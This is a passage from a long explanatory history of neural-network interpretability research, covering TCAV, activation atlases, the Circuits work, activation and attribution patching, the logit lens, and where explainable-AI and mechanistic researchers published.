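Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a successor. Some results were reassuring, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. For the class "dumbbell", they collected only 30 pictures of each concept from an image search, and "arms" ranked as more important than the other concepts. DeepDream, an earlier Google technique related to feature visualization, had already suggested this association by producing pictures of dumbbells with arms attached, and TCAV quantified it.

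To test TCAV where the right answer was approximately known, the team wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured how much each network's accuracy fell, to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. The networks relied more on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers their reliance depended on how accurate the training captions had been.

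They then showed 50 people recruited online saliency maps from two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment is good evidence that the maps misled people, but it leaves open whether TCAV would have helped them, because participants did not see TCAV scores.

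In a test closer to real use, the team applied TCAV to a network that graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. One doctor's reaction doesn't show that TCAV improves diagnoses, but she had learned something specific about the model that she could act on.

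For a safety researcher, TCAV's main limitation is that someone has to think of a concept before testing it. In the auditing game that Olah's team later played, an auditor with TCAV could have tested "dog" and "cat" against the class "rifle", but only after suspecting that the animals were linked to the class. Kim and colleagues listed finding concepts automatically as future work.

### One interface for features and attribution

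While Kim's team developed TCAV, Olah and others at Google Brain were also working out how to attribute a decision to something more meaningful than pixels. Kim's team used DeepDream code from Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert to generate images for their concept vectors, and thanked Olah for sharing early work on attribution to meaningful channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) described its channel attribution as similar to TCAV.

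*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* grew out of interface demonstrations that Alexander Mordvintsev built in 2015. Olah generalised them in 2017 and added attribution. Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher at Google Brain according to Google's announcement of the article, then created most of the final interfaces. He and Olah worked out a "grammar" for combining the parts and related it to research in machine learning and human-computer interaction.

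They complained that machine-learning researchers had invented feature visualization and attribution but studied them separately, and usually presented the results in simple displays such as heatmaps. Interface designers, they argued, had built rich displays but seldom used these methods. Each method supplies what the other lacks, because feature visualization can suggest what a neuron detects and attribution can suggest whether that detection influenced the decision.

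Combining them raised the problem of scale. A user can add up the attribution at each position in the cube of activations, which shows where the evidence is but not which detectors found it. Adding it up for each channel shows that a floppy-ear detector mattered, but not where the ear was. Attribution for single neurons shows both, but there are far too many neurons to examine.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* offers a compromise based on matrix factorization. The cube becomes a table A with a row for every position and a column for every channel, which an algorithm approximates as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

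A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of channels that tend to fire together, and the matching column of W shows where that group is active. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, one group might cover the dog's head and another the cat's. The user can then look at a few groups, each with its own visualization and effect on the output, instead of thousands of neurons.

The algorithm fits these groups to a single photograph. A new photograph needs new groups, and what someone learned about the old ones does not carry over. The method therefore suits explaining one decision, but is much less useful for predicting what the network would do with photographs nobody has tried.

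Olah and his co-authors also asked whether users could trust the interfaces. They wrote that attribution could be unreliable across many layers, where inputs interact in complicated ways, but was reliable between neighbouring layers because the connection there is nearly linear. Circuits research later concentrated on those connections. They also proposed that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to false conclusions about the model, a standard that depends on the users as well as the network.

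### A map of a whole layer

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to show everything a layer represents instead of its response to one photograph. They compared the older approach to looking at individual trees when you want a map of the forest.

They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and took the activations at one random position in each, producing a million vectors of up to several hundred numbers each. They used a program called UMAP to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors in each square, generated a feature visualization of the average, and labelled the square with the class that the average most supported.

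The resulting atlas of a middle layer has a region of animal heads, followed by fur, legs, the ground under the legs, and then beaches and water. People can also filter the atlas for one class. In the next layer, the parts that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. The network uses the same window detectors for both classes and distinguishes the classes by what surrounds the windows.

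The atlas also exposed the network's mistakes. In the part that supports "great white shark", one square looked like a baseball. The network was apparently using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

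They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* adds that a patch of noodles made the network label a frying pan as a wok 45% of the time, and that some patches worked in up to 93% of cases. Automated attacks were already far more effective, but these patches were interesting because people designed them from what they had understood about the network, so each success confirmed a prediction.

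Carter and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the atlas. It shows only what occurs in the sampled photographs, and its layout depends on the settings of the mapping program. Similar features appear at random locations in the atlases of different layers, and a researcher can learn little by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. Averaging is also a problem for safety, because a rare feature may disappear among its neighbours in a square. The most important limit for later work was that the atlas loses the network's combinatorial structure. It shows that a layer can represent "water" and "crane" but not how earlier layers build them or how later ones combine them.

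By then, Olah and Ludwig Schubert worked at OpenAI, while Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson were at Google. OpenAI presented the atlas as a step towards auditing networks and ensuring that they are safe where the stakes are high, and called the collaboration "safety-relevant research". In a Google post with the same title as the article, Carter (2019) hoped the atlas would help make machine learning "more accessible and interpretable" and pointed readers to code they could run in a browser. The research fitted both descriptions, and the collaborators did not have to choose between the two communities.

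### What circuits research kept and dropped

The Circuits thread began a year after the atlas and used the same network and many of the same pictures. The atlas had mapped the features the network represents, and Circuits investigated how the network's weights compute them.

| | *Building Blocks* and the atlas | Circuits from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons, groups fitted to one photograph, averages of similar activations | Neurons and directions that keep their meaning across photographs |
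| How researchers see a unit | Feature visualization | Feature visualization, real photographs and artificial test images |
| How units connect | Attribution, which depends on the photograph | Weights, which are the same for every photograph |
| Sign of success | A display that informs users without misleading them | A correct prediction of what an edit to the weights will do |

The second row shows the greatest continuity. Olah and colleagues still used feature visualization to establish what makes a neuron fire, and their glossary refers readers to both earlier articles for an intuition for directions in a layer. They also credited Mordvintsev's early explorations with making all their work on GoogLeNet possible.

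*Zoom In* replaced attribution with weights, which solved the problem that the atlas had left open. The weights record how a car detector combines wheels and windows across all photographs. The groups fitted to one photograph were therefore no longer needed, nor was the grammar for designing interfaces. *Zoom In* also has no end user like the doctor who examined the retinopathy model. Its intended reader is a researcher willing to spend thousands of hours on one network.

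Olah and colleagues found new advisers for this kind of work. They thanked neuroscientists for sharing "hard-won lessons" about method, and one of them, Brian Wandell, had urged them in 2019 to study families of neurons. The curve detectors, which form such a family, became the best-tested example in the thread. Olah and colleagues also kept their ties to visualization. Olah had first presented the ideas at a visualization workshop, and in the article they thanked Wattenberg and Satyanarayan for comments on its framing.

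### The people who crossed

Shan Carter moved furthest, from interactive graphics to the central method of mechanistic interpretability, and Olah was his colleague at every stage. Carter co-authored *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018 and was still a software engineer at Google when he published the atlas in March 2019. By March 2020, he was at OpenAI as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In June 2022, Olah listed him among the people whose conversations had shaped Olah's essay on variables. In October 2023, Carter co-authored *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model.

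After his time at Google, Satyanarayan gave feedback on the atlas and on *Zoom In*, but he built his career as a professor at MIT, where he leads a group that studies visualization. He had done the most to connect Olah's methods to human-computer interaction, but he was only an adviser when the research moved on to circuits.

At PAIR, Adam Pearce made interactive articles that explain machine learning to the public, and in 2021 he co-authored the paper on the interpretability illusion in BERT with Viégas and Wattenberg. By 2025, he was at Anthropic, where he was among the main contributors to its research on tracing circuits in large language models. He had thus published a serious criticism of assigning meanings to neurons before he joined the best-known group that does it.

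Been Kim stayed at Google, and her work spanned both communities. She helped write the randomization tests for saliency maps, and in 2023 she was a senior author on the paper that showed feature visualizations could be made misleading. Between those two projects, she and Pearce joined Tom McGrath and others at DeepMind to study which human chess concepts AlphaZero acquires during training. McGrath had also influenced *Zoom In* by pointing out how closely interpretability resembled a science without an agreed paradigm.

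David Bau came from academic computer vision. His 2017 work on what neurons detect included a collection of labelled images, from which Kim and colleagues took some of their concepts. In 2019 he reviewed the atlas under his own name. In 2022 he co-authored the ROME paper on editing facts in language models. Nanda classed the paper as non-mechanistic in his guide, but Bau had been in contact with Olah's circle for years by then, so the classification cannot have been due to his being a stranger to them.

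Wattenberg and Viégas are the strongest evidence that one person could belong to both communities. Olah wrote that feedback from Wattenberg had greatly improved his own 2022 essay arguing for reverse engineering. That year, Wattenberg, Viégas and Bau also co-authored a paper on the board game Othello. Its first author, Kenneth Li, was a student at Harvard, where Wattenberg and Viégas had become professors.

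### What the Othello paper did

Li and his co-authors trained a small transformer to predict the next legal move from a list of earlier moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model might have learned only which moves tend to follow which, or it might have learned to track the pieces.

To find out, they trained probes to identify the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one extra layer were highly accurate. They then changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example with one piece flipped from black to white. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

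The experiment resembles TCAV. In both, researchers define a concept, train a classifier to find it in the activations, and test how changing the activations affects the output. The Othello paper went further by making a large change to the activations and comparing the result with a known rule. Its subject, whether a language model has an internal model of the world, also mattered a great deal to safety researchers.

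In early 2023, Neel Nanda, by then a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, revisited the result and found that linear probes work well after all if they classify each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rules apply to each. Wattenberg then wrote a paper with Nanda and Andrew Lee on these linear representations. The paper corrected one of the earlier paper's conclusions and showed that the concept people would naturally choose was not the one the model used, which is a risk for any method that starts from the user's concepts.

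### Which way the ideas travelled

Until 2019, the exchange went both ways. Olah's circle gave Kim's team code and early results on attribution. Visualization researchers contributed interfaces to Olah's articles and an account of how to design them, and one of these researchers, Carter, was a lead author. The record does not show who first thought of attributing decisions to directions in a layer, and the two teams probably influenced each other while working on it.

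After 2019, most of the visible movement was towards circuits and, later, language models. Carter and Pearce took their skills to AI companies that wanted to reverse-engineer networks. The work that came back mostly reached other researchers. The Othello exchange improved a scientific result, and Kim's criticisms gave mechanistic researchers better reasons to test their pictures. It is much harder to find a circuit that PAIR turned into a tool for a doctor or a loan officer, partly because PAIR released its main tools before anyone had published a circuit in a language model.

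These careers are evidence against the idea that the communities separated because they did not know each other. They only partly support the third view, because it was easier for people to work in both communities than to combine the communities' purposes. Wattenberg advised on circuits and co-led a group devoted to users, but *Zoom In* still left out the parts of the earlier work that had been designed for users. Almost everyone in this history also worked at Google or knew someone who did. An explainable AI researcher at a hospital or a law school had no such route into Olah's circle, and a catalogue of curve detectors would not have helped the doctor who wanted the retinopathy model to pay less attention to aneurysms.

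## The same methods under different names

Kim, Wattenberg and Pearce could follow both literatures because they worked with people in both communities. Other researchers had to rely on the wording of titles and abstracts, which did not reliably show who was doing similar work.

| Explainable AI or NLP interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reverse engineering | Overlap. An explanation gives a person a few causes of one decision. Reverse engineering describes a computation, whether or not the description suits anyone in particular. |
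| Faithfulness of an explanation | Faithfulness of a circuit | Overlap. A faithful explanation matches what the model computes. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's performance on one task. |
| Concept, such as "striped" | Feature, such as a curve of one orientation | Overlap. Users choose a concept and then look for its direction in the activations. Circuits researchers usually look for features first and name them afterwards. |
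| Feature of a loan applicant, such as income | Feature of a network, such as a floppy ear | Only sound alike. Income is a column in a dataset, while the floppy ear is something the network learned to represent. |
| Trust | Auditing | Overlap. Both concern whether to rely on a system, but a good audit may lower people's trust in it. |
| Causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention | Activation patching | Same basic operation. |
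| Gradient times input | Attribution patching | Almost the same formula, applied to pixels in one case and to internal activations in the other. |
| Probe | Logit lens | Overlap. Both read information out of activations, but a probe needs training and the logit lens does not. |

The term "faithfulness" probably causes the most confusion. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the argument in NLP over attention maps was partly about whether an explanation has to be faithful by definition. Later papers separated faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people merely find convincing. A circuit can be faithful in the mechanistic sense without helping anyone understand the model, since the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself.

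Even people who favour the mechanistic approach define "feature" differently. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) defines features as properties and relationships in data that people can interpret. Olah had wanted a definition that would also cover properties nobody has words for. Rabiza also calls mechanistic interpretability a particular approach to XAI, which would make it part of that field rather than a separate one.

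### One experiment with four names

The clearest case of shared work under different names is activation patching, which measures whether one part of a model affects its answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and favours "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
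2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the model now favours "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. To measure the change, Zhang and Nanda take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which they call the logit difference (LD), and calculate:

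(LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The result is 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this one activation closed three quarters of the gap. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Nanda's AI Alignment Forum post *How to think about activation patching* describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Two prompts that differ only in the landmark keep most of those circuits the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that swapping the English prompt for an Italian one about the Colosseum would instead locate where the model represents the language.

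*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took its method from statistics. In the paper's introductory example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug therefore has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

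Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, about 94 times as high. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had for "man", which is the same procedure as the patched run. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

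They also swapped "she" for "he" in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing ten attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144. In an untrained copy with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. This was causal research on a model's internals, and it studied a harm that explainable AI researchers also cared about. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the lead authors, later complained that newcomers ignored earlier work.

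Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford introduced the name **interchange intervention** in 2020 and developed the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to know what a component stores as well as whether it matters. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location holds the sum of the first two.

The network reads 1, 2 and 3, but the researcher replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The replacement is the same as in activation patching, but the test is more demanding because the researcher has to predict the new output.

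Geiger and colleagues applied this to logical relations between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT got 88% of a hard test right, and its activations partly matched the steps of a logical procedure for solving the task. A weaker model that got 46% right showed no such structure.

In the 2022 ROME paper, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a fact. They corrupted a single prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored clean activations one place at a time.

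This change matters more than the new name. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and found that adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported. When they replaced the landmark with another one instead of adding noise, the peak was far less visible. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encounters on real text. In a separate task, for example, noise made one attention head appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps.

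**Activation patching** became the usual name among safety researchers, but some also used "causal tracing" for any experiment that restores clean activations. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding "causal tracing" because it can mean either Meng's noise method or the general method.

The direction of the replacement can also change the result. Suppose a model answers correctly only if components A and B both carry the right information. Restoring A in a corrupted run does not restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A restores the answer and corrupting A has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish "denoising", which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore an answer, from "noising", which tests whether it is necessary. A reader who treats the names as synonyms could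 miss this difference.

### Who got the credit

Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig's and Geiger's teams had both used it two years earlier. A newcomer who learned the field's history from the guide would not have found their work. Zhang and Nanda corrected the attribution in 2023, citing Vig and colleagues for the technique and listing its other names in their abstract. A footnote in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) matched each of the three academic names to its source.

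Some recent papers still leave out part of this history. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes activation patching as a technique "introduced in the mechanistic interpretability literature". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the other names but presents them as synonyms. It also describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims", which is too strong because the result can depend heavily on the kind of corruption. *PatchLens* (2026) correctly traces patching to causal mediation analysis. It adapts this tool from the mechanistic literature for non-experts, the wider audience that explainable AI researchers had in mind.

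The history of the names only partly supports the view that a social divide kept researchers from noticing their shared work. Three of the four names came from academics, and researchers can develop separate vocabularies even within the same community. Vig's and Geiger's teams both worked on language and published in the same year, but they chose different terms because Vig's team borrowed from medical statistics and Geiger's from the theory of causal models.

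### How gradient attribution came back

Activation patching is slow because every replacement needs its own run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that DeepMind's Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing each one would take as many runs.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the results at once with a gradient. He had begun the project at Anthropic and gave much of the credit to Olah and others on the team there. For an activation *a* and an output *y*, the estimate is:

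(a<sub>clean</sub> − a<sub>corrupted</sub>) × ∂y/∂a

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula is gradient times input, except that it multiplies the gradient by the change in an activation instead of by a pixel's value. Olah and his co-authors had already multiplied hidden activations by gradients in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Kramár and colleagues also cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that suggested the same approximation. So the community that had chosen the word "mechanistic" to distance itself from saliency maps was using a method closely related to them.

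The estimate can be far off. Suppose the output is *a* squared, and *a* is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching changes the output from 1 to 9, an increase of 8. The gradient of *a* squared is 2*a*, which is 2 in the corrupted run, so the estimate is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, half the true effect. The estimate is too low because it applies the initial gradient to the whole change, although the gradient triples as *a* rises from 1 to 3.

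Kramár and colleagues work in the opposite direction and put corrupted activations into the clean run. The true change is then −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is (1 − 3) × 6 = −12, which overstates the change. Integrated gradients would give the exact answer here, because the average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4 and (1 − 3) × 4 = −8, but it has to compute the gradient at many points instead of one.

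Researchers use attribution patching anyway because it takes much less compute. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs two forward runs and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four runs. Nanda therefore estimates that it is 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would not test every head at every position.

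Researchers can also use the estimate as a filter and check the most promising components with real patching. Nanda recommends the estimate for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. Real patching will expose components that the estimate wrongly marks as important, but researchers may never check those it wrongly marks as unimportant. He found the estimate decent for small parts of the model, such as a single head's output. It was bad for the residual stream, the vector that every layer adds to, because replacing the whole vector is too large a change for a straight-line approximation.

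AtP*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, addresses two causes of missed components. One occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to a single token. A tiny change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full replacement might move the attention to a different token. Integrated gradients was designed for the same problem with pixels. AtP* instead recalculates the attention pattern with the replaced value and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. The extra computation is less than two runs.

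The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9.9, the estimate rises to 10, so the component stands out.

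The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from the causal theory that Vig and colleagues used in 2020, so the older vocabulary helped researchers diagnose a problem in the newer method.

AtP* still relies on a linear approximation for most of the model, so Kramár and colleagues add a check that patches random groups of low-ranked components to estimate how large an effect the method could still have missed. In their comparison, plain attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried, and AtP* did better still. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used plain attribution patching to find whole circuits and reported that it outperformed all existing automated methods.

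*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes patching as more rigorous than integrated gradients and similar methods because it intervenes on the model directly. Attribution patching gives up direct intervention for speed. Unlike the early saliency maps, however, it estimates the result of a particular experiment, so researchers can check a score by running that experiment.

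### Probes and the logit lens

Both communities mean the same thing by "probe", and both have had to deal with probes that find information the model never uses. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network to show that this can happen.

A writer called nostalgebraist, working outside academia, introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. A language model normally converts its activations into scores for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final conversion to the activations of an earlier layer. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", it might show that "Paris" is already the leading candidate halfway through the model. The method doesn't require training a classifier, because it reuses the model's own output step.

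Saphra and Wiegreffe place the logit lens among probes that reuse the model's own way of processing information. The academic example they give is from 2022, two years after the forum post that introduced the logit lens, so safety researchers were not repeating academic work here. They also note that the logit lens has the same weakness as other probes. It may show "Paris" at layer 20 without revealing which components put it there or whether later layers depend on it.

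### The complaints about reinvention

In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe collected his post with Belinkov's complaint and several others from NLP researchers. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that earlier publications already contained many of the claims in one post, apart from the part about autoencoders, and that such omissions were "not atypical". Yoav Artzi thought an ability someone had found in language models was probably not new, and recalled an example from a 2014 paper. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers rediscover the curved shapes in which networks can arrange information.

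These posts show that several experienced researchers were annoyed for similar reasons. They are weaker evidence of how often reinvention happened, because Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to illustrate a divide, and short posts rarely compare the old result with the new one. A new paper may also add something even if an older paper had a similar idea. Ravfogel, for instance, made an exception for the autoencoders, although he suspected that many of the findings did not need them.

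Activation patching is better evidence because anyone can compare the procedures. The operation was the same, a popular guide credited the wrong paper, and its first users were easy to find. But Vig's team also drew on earlier work, citing causal theory from 1992 and 2001, and Geiger and colleagues list studies from 2018 onwards that had changed activations inside language models for particular tasks. The complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of how the newcomers cited earlier work, since NLP researchers also borrowed ideas but generally credited their sources.

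### What had no earlier equivalent

The account of how attention heads work together is the best candidate for something new. Vig and colleagues had studied a closely related question in 2020. They changed all the heads in GPT-2 at once and compared the effect on gender bias with the sum of the effects of changing each head separately. The two results differed by about 11% at most, so Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads worked mostly independently.

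That comparison can show whether heads amplify or weaken one another, but not what one head passes to another. Elhage and colleagues explained this for small models in their 2021 account of induction heads. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe, who readily point out earlier versions of other ideas, accept that this account went beyond existing work.

Researchers later developed path patching to test such connections. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it cannot show whether a head acts through a second head or affects the output directly while the second head merely strengthens the signal. In path patching, the replacement reaches only one chosen component. Mediation analysis had already separated direct from indirect effects, but using that idea to trace a chain of several heads through a model was new.

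Superposition is a weaker example of overlap between the two fields. Language researchers also knew about polysemantic neurons, and Andreas co-wrote a paper on them in 2020. But critics in NLP took such neurons as a reason to doubt single-neuron explanations, while Olah's group asked why they occur and how to separate their meanings. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues made this a research problem of its own by training tiny networks to find out when features start to share neurons.

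The methods for solving that problem had several precedents. NLP researchers had been turning word vectors into sparse, more readable ones since at least 2018. One anonymous critic urged Anthropic to learn from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements. That task closely resembles recovering a few active features from a layer with fewer neurons than features, so compressed sensing researchers had studied a version of the problem long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

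## Where each community published

Where researchers published affected what they read, what evidence they had to supply and whose earlier work they had to cite. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to the wrong paper. He had put the guide online himself, so no outside reviewer had checked it. A reviewer from NLP would probably have caught the mistake. Explainable AI researchers often had to satisfy a different kind of reviewer, who might ask whether an explanation had helped anyone.

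### CHI and FAccT

CHI is the main conference on human-computer interaction. Its reviewers are researchers in that field, and they usually expect evidence about people, such as an experiment, a survey or interviews. The experiments with New York apartments and with LSAT questions both appeared there in 2021.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched five years of papers from nine conferences, including CHI, FAccT and the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. They found 97 papers that tested an explanation method on people. These papers measured trust, understanding, usability or how well people performed with an AI's help. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. Reviewers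 therefore have good reason to ask for more than participants' opinions.

Most XAI papers appeared elsewhere and never met this demand. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers from the past decade. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) tested their method on people.

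The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search did not include "user study" or "participant", which Rong and colleagues used. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%, but they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five involved users. That is nearly 30 times their own figure. About three quarters of the 18,254 papers were published and the rest were preprints, so peer review alone did not make researchers test explanations on people. Of the 128 papers that did include such tests, 13 did not report the number of participants, and in many, participants were asked little more than whether they found the output explainable.

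FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in 2018 under the name FAT*. Its reviewers come from several disciplines, and a legal or philosophical argument can count as a contribution. Mittelstadt and colleagues argued for contrastive explanations at the 2019 conference, and Bhatt and colleagues presented their interviews about deployment in 2020.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified all 224 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic of 69% of them, and transparency was a topic of 26%, or about 58 papers. Explainability was the most common subject under transparency. A third of all the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, and 19% used quantitative methods such as randomized experiments.

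Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. Respondents gave it 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines. They were less sure that having reviewers from many disciplines had improved the quality of peer review, rating the effect 3.11 on a scale where 3 meant neither better nor worse. Several wanted a separate group of reviewers for each kind of expertise, but one warned that this would create silos. Respondents also raised the risk that FAccT might separate people who care about values from the main technical community. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so these views may not be typical.

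A long account of GoogLeNet's curve detectors, with no participants and no end user, would have suited neither conference.

### *Distill*

Olah's group published that account in *Distill*, an online journal he helped to edit. Its articles could include interactive diagrams, and reviewers could sign their reports, as David Bau did for the activation atlas. The founders had hoped that scientists would get academic credit for explanations and visualizations if a real journal published them.

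In July 2021, *Distill* announced a one-year break, which the editors said they might extend indefinitely. Olah was one of four people who drafted the announcement. The editors had stopped believing in the journal's original plan because open-minded institutions seemed to value good articles wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unconvinced.

The work had also exhausted the volunteers who ran the journal. They had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles, and then had to accept or reject work by authors they had been mentoring. Few people had the skills to write such articles, so the editors wrote a good share of them. Critics accused them of using the journal to promote themselves, so they avoided publishing several of their own articles.

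The editors concluded that most researchers should publish their work themselves. They acknowledged that peer review can catch errors and give junior researchers feedback, but doubted that journals were the best way to do either. They also acknowledged that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism, and they offered no specific replacement for that. They preferred informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing. In their experience this was faster and more constructive, partly because the reviewers were helping "someone they know".

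Feedback from an author's acquaintances works well when they know the relevant literature. But if they all entered the field by the same route, they may all miss a similar experiment from another community. Formal reviewers can miss it too, but an editor can at least choose a reviewer the author has never met.

### The Alignment Forum and Anthropic's own site

Safety researchers already had another outlet in the Alignment Forum, a website opened in 2018 for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Authors can post work of any length on the day they finish it, and readers can question them in the comments. Few conference papers get the kind of public discussion that Hubinger's post about Olah's views received, with comments from Olah and his team and a later review by Filan.

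The forums also made publishing easier for people without an academic position. The logit lens first appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, where anyone with an account could post an idea without persuading a programme committee that it was finished.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted even preprints, which helps explain why many NLP researchers did not know about the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that safety researchers may have taken the absence of NLP researchers from the forums as a lack of interest.

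Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread began in December 2021, five months after *Distill* announced its break from publishing. The Thread is a website for the company's interpretability reports, which have interactive figures like *Distill*'s and no page limit. Olsson and colleagues used the space to rate their evidence on induction heads claim by claim, which a conference paper of eight or nine pages would have had little room for.

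The thread soon had more influence on the field than most conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's research often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic community. They list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to the company's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders, as well as seven earlier or parallel NLP papers on sparse encoding.

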